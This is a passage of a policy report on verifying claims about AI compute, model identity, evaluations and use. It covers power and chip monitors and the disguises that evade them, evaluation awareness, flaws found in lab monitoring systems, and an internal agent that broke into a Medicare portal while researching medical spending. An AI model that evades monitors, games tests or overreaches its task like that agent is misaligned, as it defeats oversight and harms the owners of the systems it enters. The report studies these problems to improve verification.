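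The monitor would have passed a check in which inspectors ran some ordinary training themselves, because it still flagged more than 99% of such training while missing the hidden run. Kimpson concludes that the verifier has to witness the recording being made, and that its test samples must resemble the hidden work it wants to detect. The recording should also cover several days, because with a short recording from a single day, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

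The cable results may not transfer well to other settings. Both experiments used an H200 that Amodo hosts, and Kimpson's used a single model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Kimpson also tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on the new recordings. One caught all three runs that hid training alongside inference, but it also labelled every window of honest prompt-reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of the prompt-reading but completely missed one of the three runs. Neither performed as well on these recordings as the 97% figure would suggest.

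### One meter for the whole building

A meter on the building's power supply would be much easier to install than thousands of probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one that takes at least two readings a second. Their program tracks the rhythm of training as it changes speed. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1% of windows.

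Of the eight disguises tested, the only one that worked was drastically varying the amount of work in each training step. It hid up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but over a whole day the program still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, training with this disguise took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

This is encouraging, but the power readings came from a simulation, and nobody has yet repeated the test on a real data centre with many chips. Other machines with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

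A harder question for a power meter is how much work the chips did. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calculates β, the largest amount of hidden work that a power record can't rule out, as a share of what the machine could do. Leaving out overheads such as cooling, the energy limit is:

β = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden

Here h is the share of capacity the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy one declared operation might take, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation might take. The cheater runs the declared work as efficiently as possible and uses the saved energy for hidden work. For example, if the declared work uses half the capacity, each declared operation takes between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, and a hidden one takes 0.8, then β is 0.5 × (1.2 − 0.8) / 0.8 = 0.25. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves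 free.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* reports a worst-case β of 1.16, based on measurements on Nvidia A100 chips. β can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a simpler number format, which lets the chip do more operations per second. One schedule that used the same energy as honest work had a β of at least 0.41. With the strictest extra checks, including rerunning the declared work to measure its energy use, β fell to 0.059.

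If the same shares applied to the cluster of 30,000 H100s, a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 94 days at a β of 0.41 and about 1.8 years at a β of 0.059. A total power reading is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it could become quite useful once the verifier can rerun the declared work.

### Ten thousand monitors

A false alarm rate that looks low on one chip can be unworkable in a data centre. If 10,000 independent monitors each raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours on average, they would together raise about 1,140 an hour, more than any inspectorate could investigate.

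The rate is also very uncertain because it is estimated from a single event. A standard 95% interval runs from about 30 to 6,300 alarms an hour across the 10,000 monitors. For chips that are answering prompts, which produced no alarms in a test of less than half an hour, the upper limit is 63,000 an hour. A longer trial would narrow this uncertainty with little effort, since at the observed rate ten chips would produce about 100 false alarms in less than four days.

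A large training run uses many chips at once, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only clusters of them. At 1,140 false alarms an hour, about 19 would start each minute, whereas a run that began on 1,000 chips together might set off 1,000 alarms within seconds. This works less well if the false alarms aren't independent. For example, a software update might change the current in every chip at the same time, which would look like the start of a large run.

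The building meter has an advantage here because a 1% false alarm rate over the 288 five-minute windows in a day means about three false alarms for the whole building.

### Reinforcement learning looks like inference

Even a perfect monitor might not give a government the information it wants. Checking that chips do no training is a proxy for checking something like whether the company is making a more capable model there. Reinforcement learning weakens this proxy because most of its compute can go to generating the model's attempts at a task, which is inference.

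Suppose a reinforcement learning run uses 90% of its compute to generate attempts. The developer could generate them on 9,000 chips in the declared data centre and update the weights on 1,000 chips in another building. The claim that the data centre does only inference would be true, and monitoring would correctly detect no training there. The claim would also be true if the chips were generating synthetic data for a later model. The experiments on chip readings don't address this problem, because the training runs that Rahman and Tajdari list include supervised training, several ways of splitting a run across chips, and fine-tuning, but no reinforcement learning.

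The one remaining sign would be large files that keep arriving over the network, because the chips that generate attempts need fresh copies of the weights as the model improves. A verifier who could see that the weights kept changing would have good reason to ask why. The second claim, about which model the chips serve, is therefore a better test for hidden reinforcement learning than the first, because each update creates a new set of weights that wouldn't be on a list of permitted models. However, the second claim wouldn't catch a company that used a permitted model to write training data, because the chips would be running a model on the list.

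### Which model is it?

To check a model's identity, the parties first need to define it. A company can register a fingerprint of the model, a hash of its weights, without handing over the weights. The fingerprint changes if any weight changes. A commercial name is too vague because it can cover several versions with different weights, such as the original model and one compressed to run more cheaply. The parties would have to list every permitted version in the agreement, or specify which changes are small enough to ignore.

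Attestation is the quickest way to check the fingerprint. When the chips load a model, protected hardware calculates the fingerprint of the weights and software and signs it with a private key. The verifier then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the registered one, so it can learn that the chips loaded M without receiving M itself.

The verifier has to trust the hardware that signs the statement. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a scheme for rival states, says they are unlikely to have this trust. Neither state can be sure that a commercial chip company could resist a foreign government or the company's own. The draft mentions researchers who hid a malicious function in a chip by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon. They added no circuits and left the layout alone, so the change was nearly impossible to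 find even with an electron microscope. Attestation is more convincing when a regulator checks a company that bought its chips from someone else, because the company would have to break another firm's security to lie.

The draft instead relies on recomputation and network taps. It builds on the device by Cankaya and colleagues that sends the verifier hashes of a data centre's traffic. In the draft, the company also receives a copy of the hashes, so it can check that the tap sends nothing else. When the verifier challenges some of the hashes, the company puts the matching data into a sealed computer system inside its own building. That system contains one computer the verifier trusts and one the company trusts. Each computer checks that the data match the hashes, then reruns M on the recorded prompt. If the two computers agree, the verifier receives the result, which may be only a list of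 the hashes that passed.

Rerunning a large model takes powerful AI chips that neither side fully trusts. The draft's solution is to give those chips the prompt but not the recorded answer. A compromised chip then can't copy the answer and has to do the calculation to get it right.

By the same formula as for sampling records, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching a company that used another model for 1% of its answers. If the company used another model for only one hour a month, the verifier would need about 2,200 checks for the same chance.

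One matching answer is weak evidence when the answer is short. Many models would answer "Paris" to a question about the capital of France. The draft suggests also recording a compressed version of the model's internal calculations, which would differ between models even when their answers are the same.

A rerun can also fail to match even when the operator is honest, because different chips may round numbers differently or add them in a different order. The draft cites Verde, a system that fixes the order of operations so that different Nvidia chips produce identical results. A verifier could instead accept small differences, but then a slightly altered model might pass as M.

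A mismatch may mean that the company lied, or only that a machine failed, so the parties would need to agree in advance what happens after one. The draft warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation. But if the company could explain away every mismatch as a fault, the checks wouldn't deter anyone.

Taps still can't detect secret work that sends nothing out of the building. To find it, the draft would add checks on what is in the chips' memory and an account of how the chips were used over time. Power readings could help here, because the verifier can use recomputation to work out how much energy the declared work should have taken.

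Recomputation could also check training by rerunning randomly chosen steps with the declared code and data, but the wiring is harder. For inference, a tap can cover a group of a few hundred chips that communicate mostly with each other. A large training run sends huge amounts of data between many more chips, so the verifier has to monitor either the whole cluster as one unit or the much faster cables inside it.

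This technology is still at the pilot stage. Amodo is building a system with network taps and recomputation on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded red team tries to defeat verification methods. The site is a promising source of evidence because the red team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. However, Amodo's post gives no results from either project. The working draft's targets are a system that costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and takes weeks or months to install. Nobody has yet shown that a full system can meet these targets.

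### Did that model pass the tests?

The third claim is hard to check because both sides have something to keep secret. The developer doesn't want to give the tester its weights, and the tester wants to hide its questions from the developer, who could train the model to answer them.

Confidential evaluation would use the same principle as confidential computing to let the developer keep M secret and the tester keep the test secret. The developer puts M into a sealed system, and the tester adds the questions and the scoring rule. The system outputs only a signed result and fingerprints of M and the test. The verifier can then compare M's fingerprint with that of the model the data centre is serving. A match would show that the company is serving the same model that was tested. If the developer and tester are rivals, they would again need hardware that both can trust, something like the draft's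 pair of computers.

A verifier has to check separately that M ran "with its safeguards on", because many safeguards aren't part of the weights. A filter that blocks dangerous requests, for example, is often a separate program, so a fingerprint of M doesn't show whether the filter was running. The certificate should include a fingerprint of the safeguards and their settings. To check that they stay on after the test, a verifier could rerun sampled prompts through the filter and see whether it blocks the same ones that were blocked originally.

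The certificate also needs to record how the tester set the safeguards, because testers deliberately use different settings. OpenAI (2026) explained in August that some cybersecurity tests lower the safeguards to measure what a model can do, so they don't show how it ordinarily behaves in public use. Results with safeguards off help a government judge what someone might do with stolen weights, while results with safeguards on are better evidence of what a customer could do. A company could cause a lot of confusion by offering one kind of result when the government asked about the other.

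A safeguard can also be on and still fail. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, reported in October 2026 that one of its staff and a researcher from another organisation had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its models and found several new vulnerabilities. METR had also found several in a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. In both cases, a check that monitoring was on could have passed despite the vulnerabilities.

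### What a genuine result leaves unproved

A certificate can prove that M took a particular test and got a particular score. Whether the test was any good is another matter.

The first limit is statistical. If M gives no dangerous answers in 300 independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). With a million similar requests a day, that would mean up to 10,000 daily failures. People trying to get dangerous answers will also choose requests that are more likely to produce them than randomly sampled ones.

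A developer could also repeat a test until its model passes by luck. If the model has a 10% chance of passing each time, it has an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts, and the certificate for that pass would be genuine. The agreement would need to limit the number of attempts or require the developer to report them all.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that earlier work by OpenAI and Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what they do. A sealed system doesn't solve this, and might make it worse if the environment looks nothing like ordinary use.

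Tests also go out of date. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A model that gives safe answers to questions may still do something dangerous when it has hours to work and access to other computers, so an old certificate may be weak evidence that a new use is safe.

Finally, genuine results may not support the conclusion a company draws from them. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey about how staff used the models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. These criticisms would apply even if the survey results were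 true, so signing the results would not have addressed them.

### Evaluators inside the company

Closing some of these gaps requires people who can ask questions. An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside an AI company for weeks or months, with access to some of its systems and staff. The evaluator could find out which version of a model the company tested, whether it left out bad results, and what its researchers think the tests missed.

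Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms that Anthropic announced on 15 October. OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes its terms at length.

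| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
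| METR at OpenAI | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, with its records; a second assessment is under discussion |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

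METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest in the table, though it excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. METR can also publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers, so that readers know something is missing and can treat the conclusion with more caution.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises more doubts about independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

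OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

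Under its terms, Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. So Apollo can use an employee's warning to decide what to investigate, but may never be able to publish it as evidence.

thezvi objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a serious gap for a government. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the programme supports its commitment to independent assessment under the White House Accord. Officials who took that to mean a general audit would be mistaken.

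Even investigators with generous access can have too much material to read themselves. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which three researchers had six days on site. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) The researchers had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgment and reliability than human researchers. A team of six with four months has more people and time, but also a larger subject to cover.

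Embedded evaluators probably suit a regulator better than a rival state. A regulator could require access by law and choose the evaluators itself, which would remove two of the main objections to current programmes. Neither the US nor China is likely to let the other's experts read a leading laboratory's code and talk freely to its staff. Between rival states, human inspectors would have a more limited job, such as watching the reference recordings, inspecting the taps and making sure nobody changes the wiring.

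## What is a model being used for, and what has it done?

A verifier may know that a data centre serves model M, with its safeguards on, and still not know whether M is helping a hospital, an army or a burglar. A government that asks what M is used for could want any of five claims:

- Only the listed customers have access to M.
- No more than a stated share of the company's compute goes to a certain purpose, such as AI research.
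- Nobody uses M for a forbidden purpose, such as choosing military targets or following people through a city.
- A particular customer used M only in permitted ways, for example to test its own computers.
- The company reported every serious incident, and did so on time.

Good evidence for one of these can be useless for another. A company may know who all its customers are but not what a given customer did on a given day. An army may use M through a contractor and so not appear on the customer list.

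### Why purpose is harder to check than computation

Recomputation can confirm that M gave a certain answer to a certain prompt, but not what anyone did with the answer. If M finds a flaw in a web server, the owner can use the answer to repair the server and an intruder can use it to break in, and both may have typed the same request. Users can also lie about their reasons. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Rerunning those prompts would only have confirmed that the declared model gave the recorded answers.

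Some purposes leave a trace in the data. A program that unlocks a phone compares one face with one stored face. The same program can find a demonstrator in a crowd by comparing every face with a list that may hold millions. Each comparison uses the same calculation, but a verifier could limit the length of the list.

The practical way to deal with purpose is usually to replace it with a claim about users, data or actions. This proxy will sometimes be wrong. List length, for example, can mislead, because police looking for a missing child among many suspected sightings may need a long list, while an agent following a single dissident needs only one entry.

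Much of the evidence for these replacement claims comes from the companies whose conduct is in question.

| Evidence | Who produces it | What an outsider can test |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity checks | Cloud companies and model developers | Whether a false identity gets through |
| Usage logs | Cloud companies and model developers | Whether sampled records are genuine, given access to them |
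| Summaries of conversations | Model developers | Whether the totals are consistent; checking the sorting requires the conversations |
| Misuse reports | Model developers | Individual cases where a victim or another company has evidence |
| End-use conditions on chips | The buyer, who makes the promise, and the seller or export officials, who follow it up | Who operates the chips on the day of a visit |
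| Audits | An auditor, mostly from company records | The auditor's method and independence |

### Who the customers are

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. Such checks on large training runs would affect few people. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, renting the 32,000 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $207 million. A cloud company can afford to investigate a customer that spends that much, including its ownership and the source of its money.

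A regulator can test the checks by trying to open accounts with false papers. If 60 attempts all fail, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of similar attempts would succeed. However, a front company may have a genuine registration, an office and a bank account, so it would probably pass more often than the regulator's test identities.

Customers can also split their orders. Ten apparently unrelated firms could each rent 3,200 chips from a different cloud company, and no seller would see an unusually large order. The firms would then have to use distributed training across the sites. To notice the pattern, a regulator would have to combine the customer lists of all ten sellers, who would consider those lists trade secrets.

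Identity checks support a much weaker claim for a model that anyone can use over the internet. They may connect an account to a person, but that person can share a password or resell access. They also cover only the company's own service. If a developer has released the weights, people can run the model on their own machines without an account.

Exported chips raise the same problem for longer. An export licence can require the buyer to promise that no army will use the chips, and officials may later visit to check. A visit can show that the chips are in the right hall and that the buyer's staff operate them, but not what the chips calculated the month before. Where the buyer's government must approve the visit, the buyer also has time to prepare. Harack and colleagues think privacy-preserving tools could make agreements to share chips or knowledge somewhat easier to verify, but they expect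 later misuse to remain the main obstacle.

### What particular users did

A usage log may record the account, the time, the model and the amount of text, and sometimes the text itself. The first four items show who used the model and how heavily. Only the text shows much about what the model was used for or what it did, and the developer doesn't keep the text under some contracts with business customers.

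Developers also publish summaries that leave out individual conversations. Anthropic published one on how people use its coding tool, covering about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Another report sorts use into personal, educational and work purposes. Anthropic has publicly released data from that report's series, so outsiders can repeat the calculations.

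They can't redo the sorting, because that requires the conversations. In Anthropic's method, a model summarises each conversation, a program groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups large enough to hide the individuals in them. This works well for learning that many people use Claude for coding, but poorly for showing that nobody uses it for something rare. Twenty sessions out of 400,000 are 0.005% of the total, and the minimum group size might exclude them.

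One company's customers may also differ from other AI users. An early edition of Anthropic's index put 37.2% of queries to Claude in computer and mathematical fields, but Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) pointed out that this could reflect Claude's popularity among programmers. A government that wanted to know how its population uses AI would need comparable figures from several developers.

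Misuse reports have the opposite bias, because they describe the rare cases a developer caught. Another company can confirm some details, for example if the same attacker used its servers. But a rise in closed accounts from 200 one year to 500 the next may mean more misuse or better detection.

A regulator could distinguish these by having its staff open accounts, make an agreed set of forbidden requests, and count how many the developer caught. If the developer caught 80 out of 100, its published total would probably leave out a fair number of real cases too, and perhaps a larger share, since real offenders try harder to hide.

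### Monitoring and privacy

The case for monitoring is strongest where the harm would be severe and only the provider could see it coming. For example, only the provider can notice that an account has spent a month asking how to grow and spread a virus, and it can act before anyone is hurt.

But people also tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and legal troubles, and monitoring for rare crimes mostly flags people who have done nothing wrong. If a service has 10 million users and 100 of them want help with a serious attack, a filter that catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would produce 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Someone would have to read the private conversations of about 100 innocent people for each attacker found.

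More automated review would reduce how many conversations people read, but it could discard an important one. Anthropic already reviews its internal AI agents this way. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, its system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a human.

Another objection is that governments could later use the system for other purposes. A sealed computer could run an agreed filter over a sample of conversations and release only a count, so no official would read the conversations. This would protect privacy, but whoever chooses the filter decides what gets counted. The same equipment that counts conversations about nerve agents could count conversations about a planned strike, and a government could ask for names next. An agreement would therefore need to fix the list of questions governments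 can ask, publish it, and make it hard to change.

Monitoring also misses people who run openly released models themselves, so a determined attacker can avoid it while ordinary customers can't. Between rival states, a log of what a country's companies and officials ask a model would be valuable intelligence, whatever its stated purpose under the treaty.

These objections count heavily against giving governments the logs, but less against requiring developers to monitor for a short list of severe harms. A regulator would test the monitoring by planting requests, and could obtain individual conversations only through a court. There would still be false alarms, and users would have to trust the developer with their conversations, as most already do.

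### How much compute goes to each purpose

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how it divides its research compute. During a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute used for AI research and development went to safety work, and the share was about 12% for research driven by AI itself. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the company warned that such figures only roughly indicate a lab's attention to safety, because safety research can take a lot of time without needing much compute.

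Shares like this are easy to misread. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the 6% to 12% as computing resources used for "safety monitoring", which is narrower than safety work. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that a "low double-digit percentage" of his company's total computing power went to improving alignment, meaning how well models do what people intend. His figure is a share of everything OpenAI runs, including service to customers, while Anthropic's is a share of research alone. Without both totals, nobody can tell which company devotes more computing power to this work.

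An auditor could check such a share by drawing chip-hours at random from the job records, which gives large jobs more weight, and asking what each sampled job was for. The auditor should also choose which week to sample. The classification of some jobs would still be open to dispute. For example, a model trained to find flaws in software might both protect the company from its own agents and be sold as a product the next year, and the company would have a strong incentive to label the training as safety work.

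### Claims that military or surveillance use is absent

The claim that no army uses M is negative, so verifying it requires showing that nothing was left out. It also requires knowing the purpose of each use, which can be hard to tell from the task itself. Planning ammunition deliveries is much like planning supermarket deliveries, and a military doctor may ask the same question as a civilian one.

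American export law deals with part of this by treating military end users and military end uses separately. A claim about users is easier to check, because an auditor can compare a customer list with public defence contracts and ask resellers to identify their own customers. But a claim that M has no military users would rule out an army's payroll office while allowing a civilian firm to design a missile with M. A claim about uses would cover the missile, but to check it, someone would have to look at the work done with M.

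A company can make narrower claims that an outsider has some chance of refuting, such as that it has no contract with a defence ministry or that its service refuses requests to choose targets. Testers can check the second claim by sending such requests, as China's regulators do with political questions. Outsiders can't check a copy of M in these ways if it runs on a closed military network, where even the developer may have no logs. For weapons that carry their own AI, Harack and colleagues rate verification today as "very limited". An army would have to let a rival inspect both the device and its use, probably including how the weapon behaves in battle.

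A ban on surveillance would also be difficult because the state that promises not to watch its people often controls the cameras, the data and the courts that would hear a complaint. Foreign inspectors might verify that one data centre holds no large list of faces, but the state could keep the list elsewhere.

### Measuring how much AI research AI does

Another question about use is whether AI systems are taking over AI research, and the best-known answer comes from Anthropic's measurement of its own work. In its R&D Automation Index, the company reported that Claude was "leading" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human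 involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level called "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

An outside verifier would first need the list of tasks and the weight given to each. If AI leads 26 one-hour tasks at a company and people lead 74 ten-hour tasks, AI leads 26% of the tasks but about 3% of the hours. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes tracking the automation of AI research using an approach modelled on O\*NET, the American database that breaks occupations into tasks. A common list would at least stop each company from choosing its own.

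The ratings also need checking, because the line between AL3 and AL4 depends on how closely a person directed the work, and a small bias in the rater could change the result a lot. If 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, and the rater wrongly rates one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, a measured 26% corresponds to a true share of about 19%. Independent people could rate a random sample of tasks again from the original records, and a sample of about 300 would give the share to within 5 percentage points. They should also rate some of February's tasks, in case part of the rise came from a change in the rating model or in how much the staff and agents wrote down.

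That would be a clear improvement on the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. The survey covered only 16 people, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), so one changed answer moves a result by 6 percentage points.

The transparency proposals that Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, published in August 2026 include several measures that would help a verifier go beyond the headline share:

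- the ratio of compute for experiments that AI designed to compute for experiments that people designed
- how often people review or correct AI's work, for each type of task
- how compute divides between training, other research and serving customers
- how much more capable the company's internal models are than its public ones
- how numbers of research staff and their use of AI change over time

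Human review of experiments is probably the easiest of these to test in depth. A log can show that someone approved an experiment, but not whether they read it, so an evaluator could slip faulty experiments into the queue and count how many the reviewers stopped. The ratio of AI-designed to human-designed experiments is harder to measure reliably, because a researcher and an agent may pass an idea back and forth until it is unclear whose it was.

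Companies' own measures are not yet comparable. OpenAI (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices it charges customers, and that the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. A price cut would lower these figures even if the agents did the same work, and a high figure doesn't show that the work was useful.

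A government concerned about pace also wants to know whether research is getting faster, which can't be determined from the 26% alone. If people would have done the work one task after another, and AI does its 26% ten times as fast, the work takes 0.74 + 0.26/10, or about 0.77 of the original time, so research goes 1.3 times as fast. If the 64% at AL3 also goes twice as fast, the time falls to 0.10 + 0.64/2 + 0.26/10, or about 0.45, and research goes 2.2 times as fast. In this example, AI saves more time on the work it merely helps with than on the work it leads. The example also supports one of METR's criticisms of the February report, that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

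Benchmark results give outsiders a partial check on whether AI progress is speeding up. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks showed a faster trend with its recent Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speedup as of August. Epoch AI can repeat its tests on any public model, but a company whose research had accelerated might withhold the results for months, so the gap between internal and public models belongs on the list.

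Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that companies publish these measures voluntarily, and that the law require public disclosure only for risk management and related matters. Voluntary publication avoids writing immature statistics into law, but a company could stop publishing a number as soon as it became alarming. They also propose letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, place staff inside the companies, which would give officials another source of information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, so an evaluator with inside access is also the person most likely to check Anthropic's index.

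A rival state would have a much harder time. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. From outside, the chips serving those agents would look much like chips serving paying programmers, possibly running the same model. To tell them apart, a verifier would have to examine the work itself or at least know which accounts requested it.

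### The Medicare breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

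Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that this took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Some rules would have shortened the delay far more than others. The table takes 12 August as the date of discovery and assumes the breach met the legal definition of an incident, which is far from certain under existing American state laws.

| Reporting rule | Latest date for the report | Days after the breach |
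|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 10 September | 83 |
| Within 15 days of discovery | 27 August | 69 |
| Within 72 hours of discovery | 15 August | 57 |
| Within 72 hours of the breach | 22 June | 3 |

Even a strict reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have left the Australian government uninformed for eight weeks, because OpenAI apparently spent most of that time unaware of the breach. Such a deadline also gives companies a reason not to look for breaches. Starting the deadline at the breach removes that incentive, but a company can't report a breach it hasn't found, and a heavy fine for late discovery might tempt it not to report the breach at all.

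The claim that would have mattered most to Canberra is therefore that OpenAI checks its agents' activity within, say, a week and tells the owner of any system they entered without permission. Prompt reporting after discovery would have added up to 26 days of warning. Kwon said in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but that he now thought it better to inform people even with partial information, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports. A rule could require a short warning first and a full account later.

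It should also say who has to receive the warning. OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. On 10 September, OpenAI could truthfully have said that it had notified the government, even though no official had read the message yet.

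The agency confirmed the vulnerability within five days of OpenAI's email telling it where to look. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said that OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites. The company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and it is using about 7,000 chips to search some 50 petabytes of records going back to November 2025.

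Canberra can't repeat that search, but it could estimate how much the search misses. Suppose OpenAI lists 100 break-ins and victims independently find 20. If 15 of those 20 are on OpenAI's list, the list seems to cover about three-quarters of the total, which would be about 133. The true total is probably higher, because the break-ins that victims notice are likely to be ones that OpenAI also finds easily. Governments could also set up decoy websites with nothing valuable on them and check whether the company reports every agent that breaks in.

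An evaluator inside the company could check the search directly, for instance by planting a known break-in among the records to see whether the search finds it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face attack, because they arose much earlier in development.

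Anthropic told the same inquiry that it was not aware of any incidents involving its models and Australian government websites. That may well be true, but before relying on it, the committee would need to know how many of Anthropic's agent runs the company had searched, how far back it had gone, and whether its search would have found a break-in like the one at Medicare.

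## How did arms control decide what to count?

Most AI claims that a verifier can check are proxies for something it can't check. Nuclear negotiators had the same problem, because no instrument measures how much harm one country could do to another. They limited things they could count or detect, and each choice left something out.

| Agreement | Goal | What it limited | What the limit left out |
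|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | End nuclear testing | Tests in the air, under water and in space | Underground tests |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Slow the build-up of long-range nuclear forces | Missile launchers | The number of warheads on each missile |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Restrain the development of powerful new weapons | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | Smaller tests |
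| INF Treaty, 1987 | Reduce the danger of a sudden nuclear war in Europe | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Similar missiles on ships and aircraft |
| Safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from the 1970s | Stop more states from getting nuclear weapons | Use of declared nuclear material | Secret facilities |

### Tests that seismometers could not identify

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion but couldn't always tell it from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. An essay in the defence magazine War on the Rocks points out that both numbers were political judgements and neither came from a technical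 expert. Each government had to decide how much uncertainty to accept, given that every visit was also a chance to spy.

Neither three nor seven inspections a year would have given much assurance alone. If there were 50 suspicious tremors in a year and one was a test, three visits to randomly chosen sites would have had a 6% chance of finding it, and seven visits a 14% chance. Inspectors needed seismologists to shorten the list first. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspectors. Both countries then moved their testing underground, so the treaty did more to reduce fallout than to slow weapons development.

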